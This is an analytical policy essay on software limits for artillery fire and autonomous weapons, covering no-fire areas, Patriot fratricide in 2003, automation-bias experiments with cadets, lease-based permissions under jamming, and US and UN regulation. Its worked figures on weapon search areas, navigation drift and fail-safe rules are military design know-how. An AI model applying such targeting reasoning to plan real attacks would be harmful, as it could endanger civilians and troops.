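The 34 rounds caused 52 casualties. If leaving a real enemy alone would have led to five, the lock is the better choice whenever more than about 9 percent of such targets are friendly. If it would have led to 38, as many as in the first accident, the threshold rises to 42 percent. The formula is only a rough guide, because it counts a wounded soldier the same as a dead one and assumes that return fire would silence the enemy. Every outdated no-fire area that a staff forgets to delete lowers p, and at some point the lock leads to more casualties than it prevents.

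The U.S. Army concluded that rules of engagement had to be specific, consistent and rigidly enforced, with permission to deviate "held at high levels". In software, this would be a lock that only a senior headquarters could override. That headquarters is less caught up in the fight and may know where both divisions' units are. But it would have to understand the situation and answer within a few minutes to be useful against real mortars.

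### Patriot crews in 2003

In Iraq in 2003, operators of the Patriot air defense system accepted its misclassification of a British Tornado and a U.S. Navy F-18. The system had classified one aircraft as a ballistic missile and the other as a missile that homes in on radars. It shot down both, killing three airmen.

The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the Secretary of Defense, reported that Patriot crews engaged all nine Iraqi ballistic missiles that threatened defended areas, and certainly or probably destroyed every one. Adding the two aircraft brings the total to 11 engagements, which matches Breaking Defense's count of Patriot launches. The aircraft therefore made up 18 percent of engagements, a rate that the U.S. Army Research Laboratory called unacceptable.

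Coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties, and Patriot shot down roughly one aircraft for every 20,000 sorties. These mistaken shootdowns still made up almost a fifth of Patriot's engagements, because friendly sorties outnumbered enemy missiles by more than 4,000 to one.

The board identified three main shortfalls. The equipment that identifies friendly aircraft by a coded radio reply performed very poorly, as it had in many exercises. Patriot batteries had such weak links to other air defense systems that a battery could be "very much alone". The third shortfall was how crews operated the system. Patriot's protocol was largely automatic, and the Army had trained the operators to trust the software. This approach made sense against a heavy missile attack, but much less sense with many friendly aircraft in the sky. The board recommended more control by operators, which would require new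 software, displays and training.

Other accounts focus more on the crews. According to Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003), an Army briefing said that Patriot officers had trained mainly on ballistic missiles for 12 years, and that some of their skills for tracking aircraft had "atrophied". Armed Forces Journal's *Not by widgets alone* reported that General Michael Vane was worried about the crews' "lack of vigilance" and "unwarranted trust in automation". In a 2017 piece for the think tank CNAS on the lessons of Patriot, John Hawley, an Army psychologist with 35 years of experience with the system, argued that an automated system with a poorly trained crew is in practice fully automated, even with a person at the console.

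Ding applies his argument about flawed software development to the same shootdowns and to the 2017 collision between the Navy's USS John McCain and an oil tanker, which killed 10 sailors. The Navy first blamed the crew, but later investigations pointed to problems with the ship's navigation software. The board's findings fit both explanations of the Patriot shootdowns. The Army had trained crews to trust software that was badly suited to the conditions, and more training alone would not have fixed the software.

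A Patriot air defense operator who trusts the software fires, but an artillery operator who trusts a flag holds fire. The artillery operator endangers people mainly by trusting the absence of a flag. Fire support staffs also usually have minutes to decide, whereas a crew facing a ballistic missile may have seconds. The closest artillery parallel to Patriot is the 4th Infantry Division's automatic counterfire of 2001.

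### Experiments on automation bias

Automation bias is the tendency to rely on an automated system more than its accuracy justifies. It leads to errors of commission, in which people follow wrong advice, and errors of omission, in which they fail to act because the system gave no warning.

Cummings and Guerlain, in *The Decision Ladder as an Automation Planning Tool*, looked for errors of commission while helping to design controls for the Tactical Tomahawk, a cruise missile that the Navy can redirect in flight. They trained 64 students at the University of Virginia for about an hour and a half. Each student then chose a missile to send against a newly discovered target, using a printed table that showed which missiles could reach it and how much time remained to decide. The students did this twice, once with the table alone and once with symbols showing how well a computer rated each missile.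 For half of the students, the computer's top choice was wrong because its formula could not take certain intelligence into account.

The students decided significantly faster with the ratings (p < 0.001), but their accuracy did not change significantly (p = 0.222). Those who received a wrong recommendation made significantly more mistakes than those who received a correct one (p = 0.024). The extra intelligence may also have made the problem itself harder, and Cummings and Guerlain cautioned that their test did not establish cause and effect. They still left the ratings out of their next prototype. The computer would continue to find missiles with enough fuel and the right warhead, and a person would choose among them without a ranking.

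The equivalent in AFATDS would be to show the operator every possible weapon and every conflict without recommending a weapon. The experiment differs from work in a real fire support element, though. The students worked on paper, made two decisions each and chose between missiles. They did not have to judge whether anyone was near the target, or make that judgment dozens of times a day.

More recently, Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment*, asked 236 cadets at the U.S. Military Academy to decide within 7 or 10 seconds whether an aircraft belonged to their own side or the enemy. The cadets then received advice, supposedly from an AI or a human analyst, and could change their answer. The advice was right or wrong at random. The researchers compared the cadets with 702 people aged 25 or under who had some university education. These people came from an earlier experiment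 on 9,000 adults in nine countries, reported by Horowitz and Kahn (2023) in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*.

In the easier rounds, where participants could check the advice against the picture, the cadets switched to a wrong answer on the AI's advice 3.9 percent of the time, compared with 9.0 percent for the public. These percentages include rounds in which the AI was right. Counting only rounds in which it was wrong, and adjusting for differences between the groups, the researchers estimated rates of 8.3 percent for the cadets and 18.2 percent for the public.

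Both groups also seemed to reject good advice often, in 44.4 percent of rounds for the cadets and 45.1 percent for the public, but these rates are probably too high. Kahn and colleagues wrote that they counted only rounds in which the AI contradicted the first answer. Yet they counted 516 cadet rounds, which is almost every easy round with AI advice. The 236 cadets had five easy rounds each, and four-ninths of those rounds came with advice, for a total of about 524. The count therefore seems to include rounds in which cadets had already given the right answer and had no reason to change it.

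Rejecting a system's good advice can kill people. Kahn and colleagues cite the American cruiser USS Vincennes, which shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988. In their account, the ship's AEGIS combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, but the crew rejected the identification under extreme stress. Ding counts the same shootdown among his examples of flawed software development, so the case does not clearly show whether the crew or the system failed.

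The cadets also switched more often when told that the adviser had "undergone extensive testing" (8.5 percent of rounds) than when told that testing was still under way (4.6 percent). Kahn and colleagues interpreted this as well-judged trust, but the adviser described as tested was no more accurate than the other, so the cadets were responding to the description. A fire support staff might respond the same way to a new release of AXS that has just passed certification.

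The experiment couldn't measure errors of omission, because participants could revise an answer only after receiving advice. This is a serious gap for artillery clearance, since nothing prompts the operator to look for a missing patrol when the system doesn't flag a mission.

Lushenko (2026), in *AI, trust, and the war room*, surveyed more experienced people, senior officers at the U.S. Army and Naval War Colleges. They rated hypothetical AI systems with different combinations of features for use in a major war. On a scale from 0 to 1, their trust averaged 0.70 for the most precise systems and 0.59 for the least precise, and they trusted systems more when a person kept some control. But none of the officers had to approve or stop an attack, so the survey can't show whether someone who distrusts a system in principle would still press "accept" when many missions are waiting.

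### Too many flags, or too few

False alarms give operators a reason to stop checking the missions that the software flags. Suppose a brigade processes 1,000 missions, of which 10 are dangerous. With a narrow buffer, the software flags nine of the dangerous missions and 91 harmless ones. Widening the buffer lets it flag all 10 but raises the number of false alarms to 390.

| | Narrow buffer | Wide buffer |
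|---|---|---|
| Missions flagged | 100 | 400 |
| Flags that are real | 9 percent | 2.5 percent |
| Time to examine every flag, at two minutes each | 3 hours 20 minutes | 13 hours 20 minutes |
| How often approving without looking is harmless | 91 percent | 97.5 percent |

An operator who approves every flagged mission unread will almost always do so without consequence, especially with the wide buffer. This habit can cancel out the benefit of the wide buffer's extra flags. If careful operators stop 90 percent of the dangerous missions flagged to them, they stop about eight with the narrow buffer. If the extra flags lower that rate to 70 percent, they stop seven with the wide buffer, even though the software flagged more of them. The wide buffer is safer only if operators still stop more than 81 percent.

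These numbers are invented, and we know of no study that has measured how much attention artillery staffs lose as flags become more frequent. In the 4th Infantry Division's 2001 exercise, review by senior officers and a lawyer may have limited routine approval despite the wide buffers.

Removing false alarms has a drawback too. Kahn and colleagues quote a 2016 review by Lyell and Coiera, who found that people made more automation-bias errors with systems that were always highly accurate than with systems whose accuracy varied. Operators who rarely see a needless flag may take the remaining flags seriously, but they may also become more confident that an unflagged mission is safe. Trainers could counter this by including missions with a patrol missing from the map, so that operators learn what the software fails to catch.

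The cadet experiment offers some evidence that training helps. Horowitz told Defense One (2026) that training could reduce automation bias in military personnel, but that the cadets' training was "probably not representative of the average military right now". The cadets weren't assigned to West Point at random, so they may have differed from the public before they arrived. They were also better at the task, getting 77 percent correct in the practice rounds against the public's 52 percent, although the gap in automation bias remained after the researchers adjusted for this. The public had taken part three years earlier, when fewer people had used AI.

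Training also has limits. *AI Safety and Automation Bias*, from Georgetown University's CSET, concludes that interfaces contribute to automation bias even among highly trained users such as pilots. According to research it cites, the designs that work best make people check the output for themselves. Explanations that are too simple or too demanding can increase misplaced trust, especially among people who know little about AI.

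An intervention window could use the same order of steps as the cadet experiment. The operator would mark the nearest friendly troops on the map before the software showed its recommendation. An operator who had to find them first would be more likely to notice that an area was missing or out of date. This would add perhaps 20 seconds to each mission, so it would be practical only if a staff's intervention points held a small share of missions.

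The developers of AXS have concentrated on making the software easier to use. In 2024, soldiers of the 10th Mountain Division requested improvements that included new colors to make targets stand out on the map, according to Kress and Castillo. A human factors engineer on the program said that simpler software would let soldiers "focus on their job and not the buttonology". That could leave them more attention for judging missions, but it also makes a careless approval quicker. If Hawley is right about poorly trained crews, soldiers should use some of the training time the Army hopes to save with AXS to practice deciding when to refuse a mission.

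## Whether such checks could keep an autonomous weapon within limits

In an artillery mission, a person or a radar finds the target, and the software compares that one location with the stored control measures. An autonomous weapon finds the target itself. The *Rolling text* (2025) of the GGE on LAWS, a group of government experts that meets under a UN weapons convention, describes such a weapon as a combination of weapons and other technology that can "identify, select, and engage a target" without human intervention.

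On October 1, 2026, the acting secretary of the U.S. Army ordered faster fielding of "autonomous fires" by fiscal year 2028, according to National Law Review's *Pentagon Seeks to Advance Autonomous Warfare Through Project Agincourt*. The phrase could cover anything from a launcher that drives itself to a missile that chooses its own target.

Proposals to restrain such weapons with software are not new. In the late 2000s, the American roboticist Ronald Arkin designed an "ethical governor", a program that would block any attack that broke stored constraints. Critics such as the computer scientist Noel Sharkey objected that a robot unable to tell a civilian from a soldier cannot apply constraints of that sort. Recognition is only one of the things that can go wrong, though. The argument for software limits depends on five premises:

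1. A commander can write the weapon's limits as places, times, weapons and types of target.
2. The stored data match the world.
3. The check covers every danger that matters.
4. The result of the check binds the weapon.
5. Exceptions reach someone with the authority and the time to decide them.

If all five hold, the weapon attacks only what its commander has allowed.

### Limits that fit in a database

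Staffs can write a good deal into AFATDS, including no-fire areas with start and end times, barred combinations of shell and fuze, and lists of target types. In its 2001 exercise, however, the 4th Infantry Division left each decision to fire near a town to a senior officer, because the likely harm to civilians depended on who was there at the time.

The stored limits can be stricter than the law, so that a commander makes the hard judgment before launch. For example, a commander might allow attacks only on warships, for one hour, in a stretch of open sea that no merchant ship uses. This approach suits open sea and some deserts, but it doesn't help much in a place like the exercise's simulated Balkans, where the enemy put its weapons in built-up areas. Limits strict enough to avoid every hard judgment there would leave the weapon with almost nothing to attack.

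Target type is also harder to enforce than place or time. An observer tells AFATDS what the target is, but an autonomous weapon has to recognize it. If the weapon searches an area with five enemy trucks and 95 civilian ones, and its software classifies each truck correctly 95 percent of the time, it will on average identify 4.75 trucks of each kind as the enemy's. Half of its attacks would hit civilian trucks, inside the permitted area and at a permitted time, and its record would list every target as an enemy truck.

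### What the stored map leaves out

The second premise failed in the Vietnam case, where a division fired on friendly mortars that nobody had reported to it. Supporters of newer systems can point out that vehicles now transmit their own positions and that NGC2 gives every staff the same data. A weapon with a camera may also detect people who are missing from the map.

But civilians do not report their positions, and neither do many foot patrols. The U.S. Army's *Simulated threat environment pushes the Army's NGC2 network to its limits* describes a July 2026 trial of NGC2 at Fort Irwin that combined live forces with simulators and computer models. Such a trial can show whether a message gets through under pressure, but not whether a battalion drew its no-fire area in the right place.

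Someone also has to keep comparing the data with the world after the weapon enters service. Congress's auditors, the Government Accountability Office, surveyed ten officials in charge of ten of the Pentagon's more than 300 AI projects. Three did not know whether anyone would continuously monitor their project after deployment, according to KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026). Some of the projects were at an early stage, which makes this less worrying. But the Pentagon's own guidelines encourage such monitoring, and without it a check that has stopped working could stay in use for a long time.

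As for the third premise, the shells at Fort Drum landed about a mile and a half from their target, an error that no check of the aim point would have caught. An autonomous weapon has an advantage over a howitzer here because it can compare its actual position in flight with the stored boundary until the last moment, whereas a headquarters check ends before the crew loads the gun. That comparison would catch many of the errors that crews make with charges and barrel settings.

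The drawback is that the weapon needs an accurate estimate of its own position. If an enemy jams satellite navigation and the estimate drifts by one meter a second, it is off by 600 meters after ten minutes. A weapon confined to a circle with a radius of 3 kilometers would then have to keep its estimated position within 2.4 kilometers of the center to be sure of staying inside. False satellite signals are more dangerous than jamming because the weapon gets no indication that its estimate is wrong, so it would not tighten its limit.

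### Advice, held messages and physical stops

Whether a check constrains the weapon depends on what happens after the check finds a conflict. Some software only displays a warning or recommendation, which people can follow or ignore. Other software withholds a message, such as the order to fire, until someone approves it. A physical stop prevents the weapon from firing regardless of orders.

Warships have long had physical stops on their guns. A firing cutout breaks a gun's firing circuit whenever the barrel points at the ship's own structure. It is reliable because that structure stays fixed relative to the gun's mount. A no-fire area around a patrol moves with the patrol, so a stop that enforced it would need current coordinates. If the coordinates were wrong, the stop would block fire into the wrong area.

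Judging by published descriptions, the three American systems compare as follows.

| System | Advises | Withholds a message | Physically prevents firing |
|---|---|---|---|
| AFATDS | Yes, with a marker and a recommended weapon | Yes, for a flagged mission until the owners approve | None described |
| JADOCS | Yes, with a shared view of targets and measures | It coordinates approvals, but no public account describes a lock on the guns | None described |
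| AXS | Yes | Its rules for holding missions are not public | None described |

The last row matters most for the future and is the least certain. A general told Bailey that AI in NGC2 would remain "a decision aid", which puts the AI in the advisory column. His remark leaves open whether AXS itself will hold a mission that violates a no-fire area.

The Vietnam case is the obvious evidence against the fourth premise, since an artillery commander fired into a no-fire zone after the zone's owner had refused permission. One can object that he could do so only because the check depended on people to stop the guns. On an autonomous weapon, the check could control the firing circuit directly, so nobody could bypass it with a radio call.

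That would restrict the weapon more than AFATDS restricts a howitzer. But withholding a message prevents firing only while the weapon is waiting for one. A howitzer crew that receives no message does not fire, whereas a weapon that received permission at launch needs no further message, so a headquarters that changes its mind has to get a message to the weapon to stop it.

#### The launcher at Fort Irwin

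A launcher that the Army tested in July 2026 is still on the howitzer's side of this divide. DVIDS, the American military's media service, reported that soldiers of the 2nd Battalion, 18th Field Artillery Regiment, tested the DeepFires autonomous rocket launcher at Project Convergence Capstone 6, an exercise scheduled for July 20 to 29 (U.S. Army, *Army announces Project Convergence-Capstone 6*, 2026). A small crew in a command vehicle directed the robotic launcher and a robotic resupply truck. The crew could be kilometers away from both, and it made all the tactical decisions.

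"Autonomous" here refers to moving and reloading the launcher. If the crew works from ordinary fire missions, each mission still has an aim point that a headquarters can check as before. If the launcher needs a command for every launch, it won't fire if the link is lost. DVIDS does not describe the launcher's software checks or its behavior when the link fails.

The test does change who is left to object to a mission. In Vietnam, the batteries protested that their target was in a no-fire zone. A robotic launcher has no crew beside it, and one section chief told DVIDS that the system "removes our role from the equipment physically altogether". The Army plans for one command vehicle to control up to four launchers. If four launchers each received a mission every four minutes, the vehicle's crew would have an average of one minute to consider each mission.

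The automatic counterfire of 2001 makes this more serious, because the launcher crew were the last people in that chain. If the Army connected a robotic launcher to the same procedure, the crew in the command vehicle would take over that role for several launchers at once. If someone later set the vehicle to forward missions automatically, the entire chain would run without anyone deciding on a particular target, even though every part of it would have existed before.

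### Someone to ask

The fifth premise holds best when exceptions are rare and the situation changes slowly. In Iraq, clearance apparently took at least five minutes for some rocket missions, even with a staff ready to answer, and an enemy launcher may leave sooner than that.

A loitering weapon, which circles over an area until it finds a target, can keep a doubtful vehicle in view while an officer looks at the picture. An artillery shell cannot wait once it is fired. The ability to wait is probably the best argument for such weapons over artillery, and it means that officers need not rush to approve exceptions.

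The argument assumes that there are enough officers and a working link. If 20 weapons are in the air, each refers three doubtful targets an hour to a person, and each answer takes five minutes, the work fully occupies five officers. Those officers also need authority over the ground where the targets are. A technician who supervises the weapons may see the picture clearly without knowing that a neighboring battalion has a patrol in the next street.

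Jamming makes the premises fail together, because a weapon that loses its link can no longer receive map changes or an order to stop, or send a query about an exception. Multiplying the chances that each premise fails, as though they were independent, is therefore a mistake. Adding a human supervisor to correct the stored map gives little protection if the same jammer cuts off both the map updates and the supervisor.

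### A search area instead of an aim point

The software can draw its buffer around a shell's aim point, but a loitering weapon has no aim point before it takes off, only an area in which it may strike anything that matches its instructions.

Let S be every point the weapon might strike, r the buffer distance and P(t) the permitted zone at time t. A headquarters can approve the launch on the map alone only if

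every point within r of S lies inside P(t), for every t from launch to the end of the flight.

Deciding what belongs in S is the difficult part. A weapon that flies at 100 kilometers an hour and has 30 minutes of fuel can reach anything within 50 kilometers, a circle of about 7,900 square kilometers. A commander is unlikely to have a permitted zone that large. If a software boundary confines the weapon to within 3 kilometers of the road junction, S shrinks to 28 square kilometers, but the approval is then only as reliable as the boundary.

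Even the small search circle, with a buffer of 300 meters, requires fire to be permitted across 34 square kilometers of ground, 121 times as much as for one shell. If 400 no-fire areas, roughly the 4th Infantry Division's number in 2001, each had a radius of 500 meters and were scattered at random over 10,000 square kilometers, a shell aimed at a random point would be flagged about 8 percent of the time. A search circle of this size, also placed at random, would touch at least one of the areas or their buffers about 84 percent of the time.

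A staff would probably cut the no-fire areas and their buffers out of the search area and let the weapon look for targets in the rest, rather than abandon five missions out of six. The weapon must then carry the map and measure its distance from the nearest no-fire area before each attack. This moves the decisive check from a headquarters, where an officer might notice something odd, to the weapon's computer in flight.

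That computer also has to allow for moving targets. Suppose the weapon begins a 20-second dive at a truck that is 400 meters from a no-fire area and therefore outside the 300-meter buffer. If the truck is driving toward the area at 60 kilometers an hour, it will cover 333 meters during the dive and be only 67 meters from the area when the weapon hits it. The software can enlarge the buffer for fast targets, or it can repeat the check during the dive and break off the attack if the truck enters the buffer. Repeating the check puts less ground off limits, but it works only if the weapon can still steer away safely in its last seconds.

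### A no-fire area drawn after launch

The requirement that the condition hold "for every t" is the hardest to meet, because nobody at launch knows what the permitted zone will be half an hour later.

In a hypothetical case, a weapon takes off at 14:00 with 40 minutes of fuel to search around the road junction. At 14:10, jamming cuts its link. At 14:15, a friendly patrol comes under fire and takes cover a kilometer from the junction, and its battalion draws a no-fire area with a radius of 200 meters around it. Every headquarters receives the new area within seconds. At 14:20, the weapon finds an enemy vehicle 350 meters from the patrol, which is 150 meters outside the no-fire area. A headquarters that checked this target would get a flag, but the weapon's map is from 14:10, so its own check finds no conflict.

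The designers have to decide beforehand what a weapon does without a link.

| Rule | At 14:20 | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Continue to the end of the flight | The weapon attacks | It misses every change to the map until 14:40 |
| Stop attacking as soon as the link fails | No attack | Even brief jamming disarms it |
| Stop when permission has gone two minutes without renewal | No attack, because permission lapsed at 14:12 | Longer jamming disarms it |

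In computer science, a lease is a permission that expires unless someone renews it. The American checklist for long-range missiles used much the same idea when it gave each airspace clearance an end time. A lease lets the battalion work out how long the weapon could start attacks using old data. If headquarters sends the updated map with every renewal, that period ends at most two minutes after the weapon's last renewal.

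A patrol that is planning to enter the area can wait out those two minutes. One that has just run for cover can't.

The right length for the lease depends on the jamming. Suppose headquarters sends a renewal every 30 seconds and a random half of them never arrive. A two-minute lease would lapse at least once in about 94 percent of 40-minute flights. A five-minute lease would lapse in less than 4 percent of them, but it would leave the patrol exposed for longer. A lapse need not end the mission, since the next renewal that arrives can restore permission.

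Commanders who expect heavy jamming can use an older method and restrict their own troops instead of the weapon. They could close all 34 square kilometers to friendly forces for the full 40 minutes, much as the corps in Iraq reserved permanent boxes of airspace for its rockets. This works without any communications. But it would have forbidden the patrol to shelter where it did, and it does not protect civilians, because nobody has told them about the closure.

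Whichever rule applies, a weapon without permission to attack still carries a warhead and is running out of fuel. The staff needs a place where the weapon can come down, and the route there also needs to be checked.

### Policy on area and time

The Pentagon set out American policy in a November 2012 directive, last revised in January 2023, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer*. The 2023 text, the Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")*, requires a weapon to complete its engagements within a time frame and geographic area that fit the intentions of its commander and operators. If it can't, it must end the engagement or get further input from an operator. A semi-autonomous weapon, which attacks only targets that an operator has selected, must not select new ones if it loses its communications link.

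These rules are sensible, but they set no maximum area or time. A commander who intends a weapon to search 500 square kilometers for six hours complies with the limit on area and time. The rules also do not settle the case of the patrol. At 14:20 the weapon was still within the area and time its commander had intended at launch, and his intentions changed only after the link failed.

The directive also requires a weapon's design to allow "appropriate levels of human judgment" when people use force. Human Rights Watch (2023) objected that neither edition makes clear what level is appropriate or who decides. There is a case for leaving "appropriate" undefined, because a ship's defense against incoming missiles and a weapon that hunts trucks near a town call for different amounts of supervision. But an engineer cannot test whether a weapon's level of judgment is appropriate the way they can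 test whether it stops attacking two minutes after losing its link.

On June 5, 2026, the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) ordered an update of the directive within 90 days, by September 3, and a review every year after that. No updated version appears to be public, so the 2023 text is the latest available to outsiders.

The memorandum also requires that military AI be controllable, which it defines as the ability to monitor a system and "take corrective action as needed". By a literal reading, a loitering weapon that has lost its link isn't controllable until the link returns, however good its stored boundary. The new directive may not apply the definition so strictly, since the same memorandum is meant to remove barriers to rapid deployment.

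Analysts want the update to address definitions. In July, a Just Security article argued for tightening them without a wholesale overhaul. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* goes further, proposing to treat the software that links sensors to weapons as a weapon system itself. Under that approach, AXS and the rules that decide which missions it holds could come under the directive, even though AXS is not a munition. That would make sense, because in the automatic counterfire of 2001 people made most of the judgments when they chose the settings.

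Congress may put part of the policy into law. On June 10, the Senate Armed Services Committee finished a draft defense bill that would require "appropriate levels of human judgment", according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*. NOTUS's *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate* notes that the bill does not specify what that judgment would involve. The bill would also require the Pentagon to report incidents involving autonomous weapons to Congress. This could be more useful than the judgment requirement, given how little anyone has published about the errors of AFATDS.

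#### The Red Cross and the UN talks

The International Committee of the Red Cross has called since 2021 for binding limits on autonomous weapons. It wants a ban on unpredictable ones and on those that target people. For the rest, it wants human supervision and restrictions on the types of target, on the duration, area and scale of use, and on the situations in which armies use them. Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026) reported that the ICRC repeated its calls for the two bans and for restrictions in November 2026.

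A simple calculation supports limiting area and duration together. It assumes that, on average, one group of people not shown on the map enters each 10-square-kilometer area per hour. The table gives the chance that nobody enters a weapon's search circle or its 300-meter buffer during the flight.

| Radius of search | 40 minutes | 10 minutes |
|---|---|---|
| 3 kilometers | 10 percent | 57 percent |
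| 1 kilometer | 70 percent | 92 percent |

The rate of arrivals is invented, and real people arrive in clusters along roads. But the result does not depend on recognition software or a working link, so limiting the weapon to small areas and short flights is a more dependable protection than a cleverer check. A weapon confined to one kilometer for ten minutes will often find nothing, though, and an army would have to know roughly where the enemy was before launching it, which removes part of its advantage over a howitzer.

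Governments have accepted the idea of such limits more readily than a treaty that would enforce them. The UN expert group's 2023 report called on states to limit the types of target and the duration and scope of operations, according to Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems*. The group then spent three years on a more detailed text. UNODA, the UN's disarmament office, lists a final report and a version of the text from June 5, 2026, which replaced the one from December. The group adopted the final report by consensus, according to a United Nations transcript from September.

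States disagree on what they adopted. According to another United Nations transcript, Türkiye said for the record that the report's references to control and human judgment create no new legal standard and should not be read as requiring constant human control. On that reading, an army could let the weapon at the road junction keep flying without its link, as long as the attack was lawful under existing rules.

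Russia and the United States argue that those existing rules are enough, according to a March Reuters article carried by Al-Monitor (2026). The laws of war already require an attacker to take precautions and weigh civilian harm, and a commander who sends a weapon to search a town for an hour with an old map may well break them. The counterargument is that these duties fall on people, and it is hard to say what a commander should have foreseen about an attack that a machine selected 40 minutes later. A fixed limit on area and duration would be much easier for commanders and courts to apply.

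By August, Stop Killer Robots (2026), which campaigns for a treaty, counted more than 70 states ready to negotiate on the basis of the expert group's text. In November, the convention's review conference gave the experts two years to develop an instrument and recommend whether it should be binding, but did not authorize treaty negotiations. Around 100 countries wanted binding rules, but the United States, Russia and Israel opposed the proposed approach, according to Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement*. The convention works by consensus, so any one of its 128 member states can block the result.
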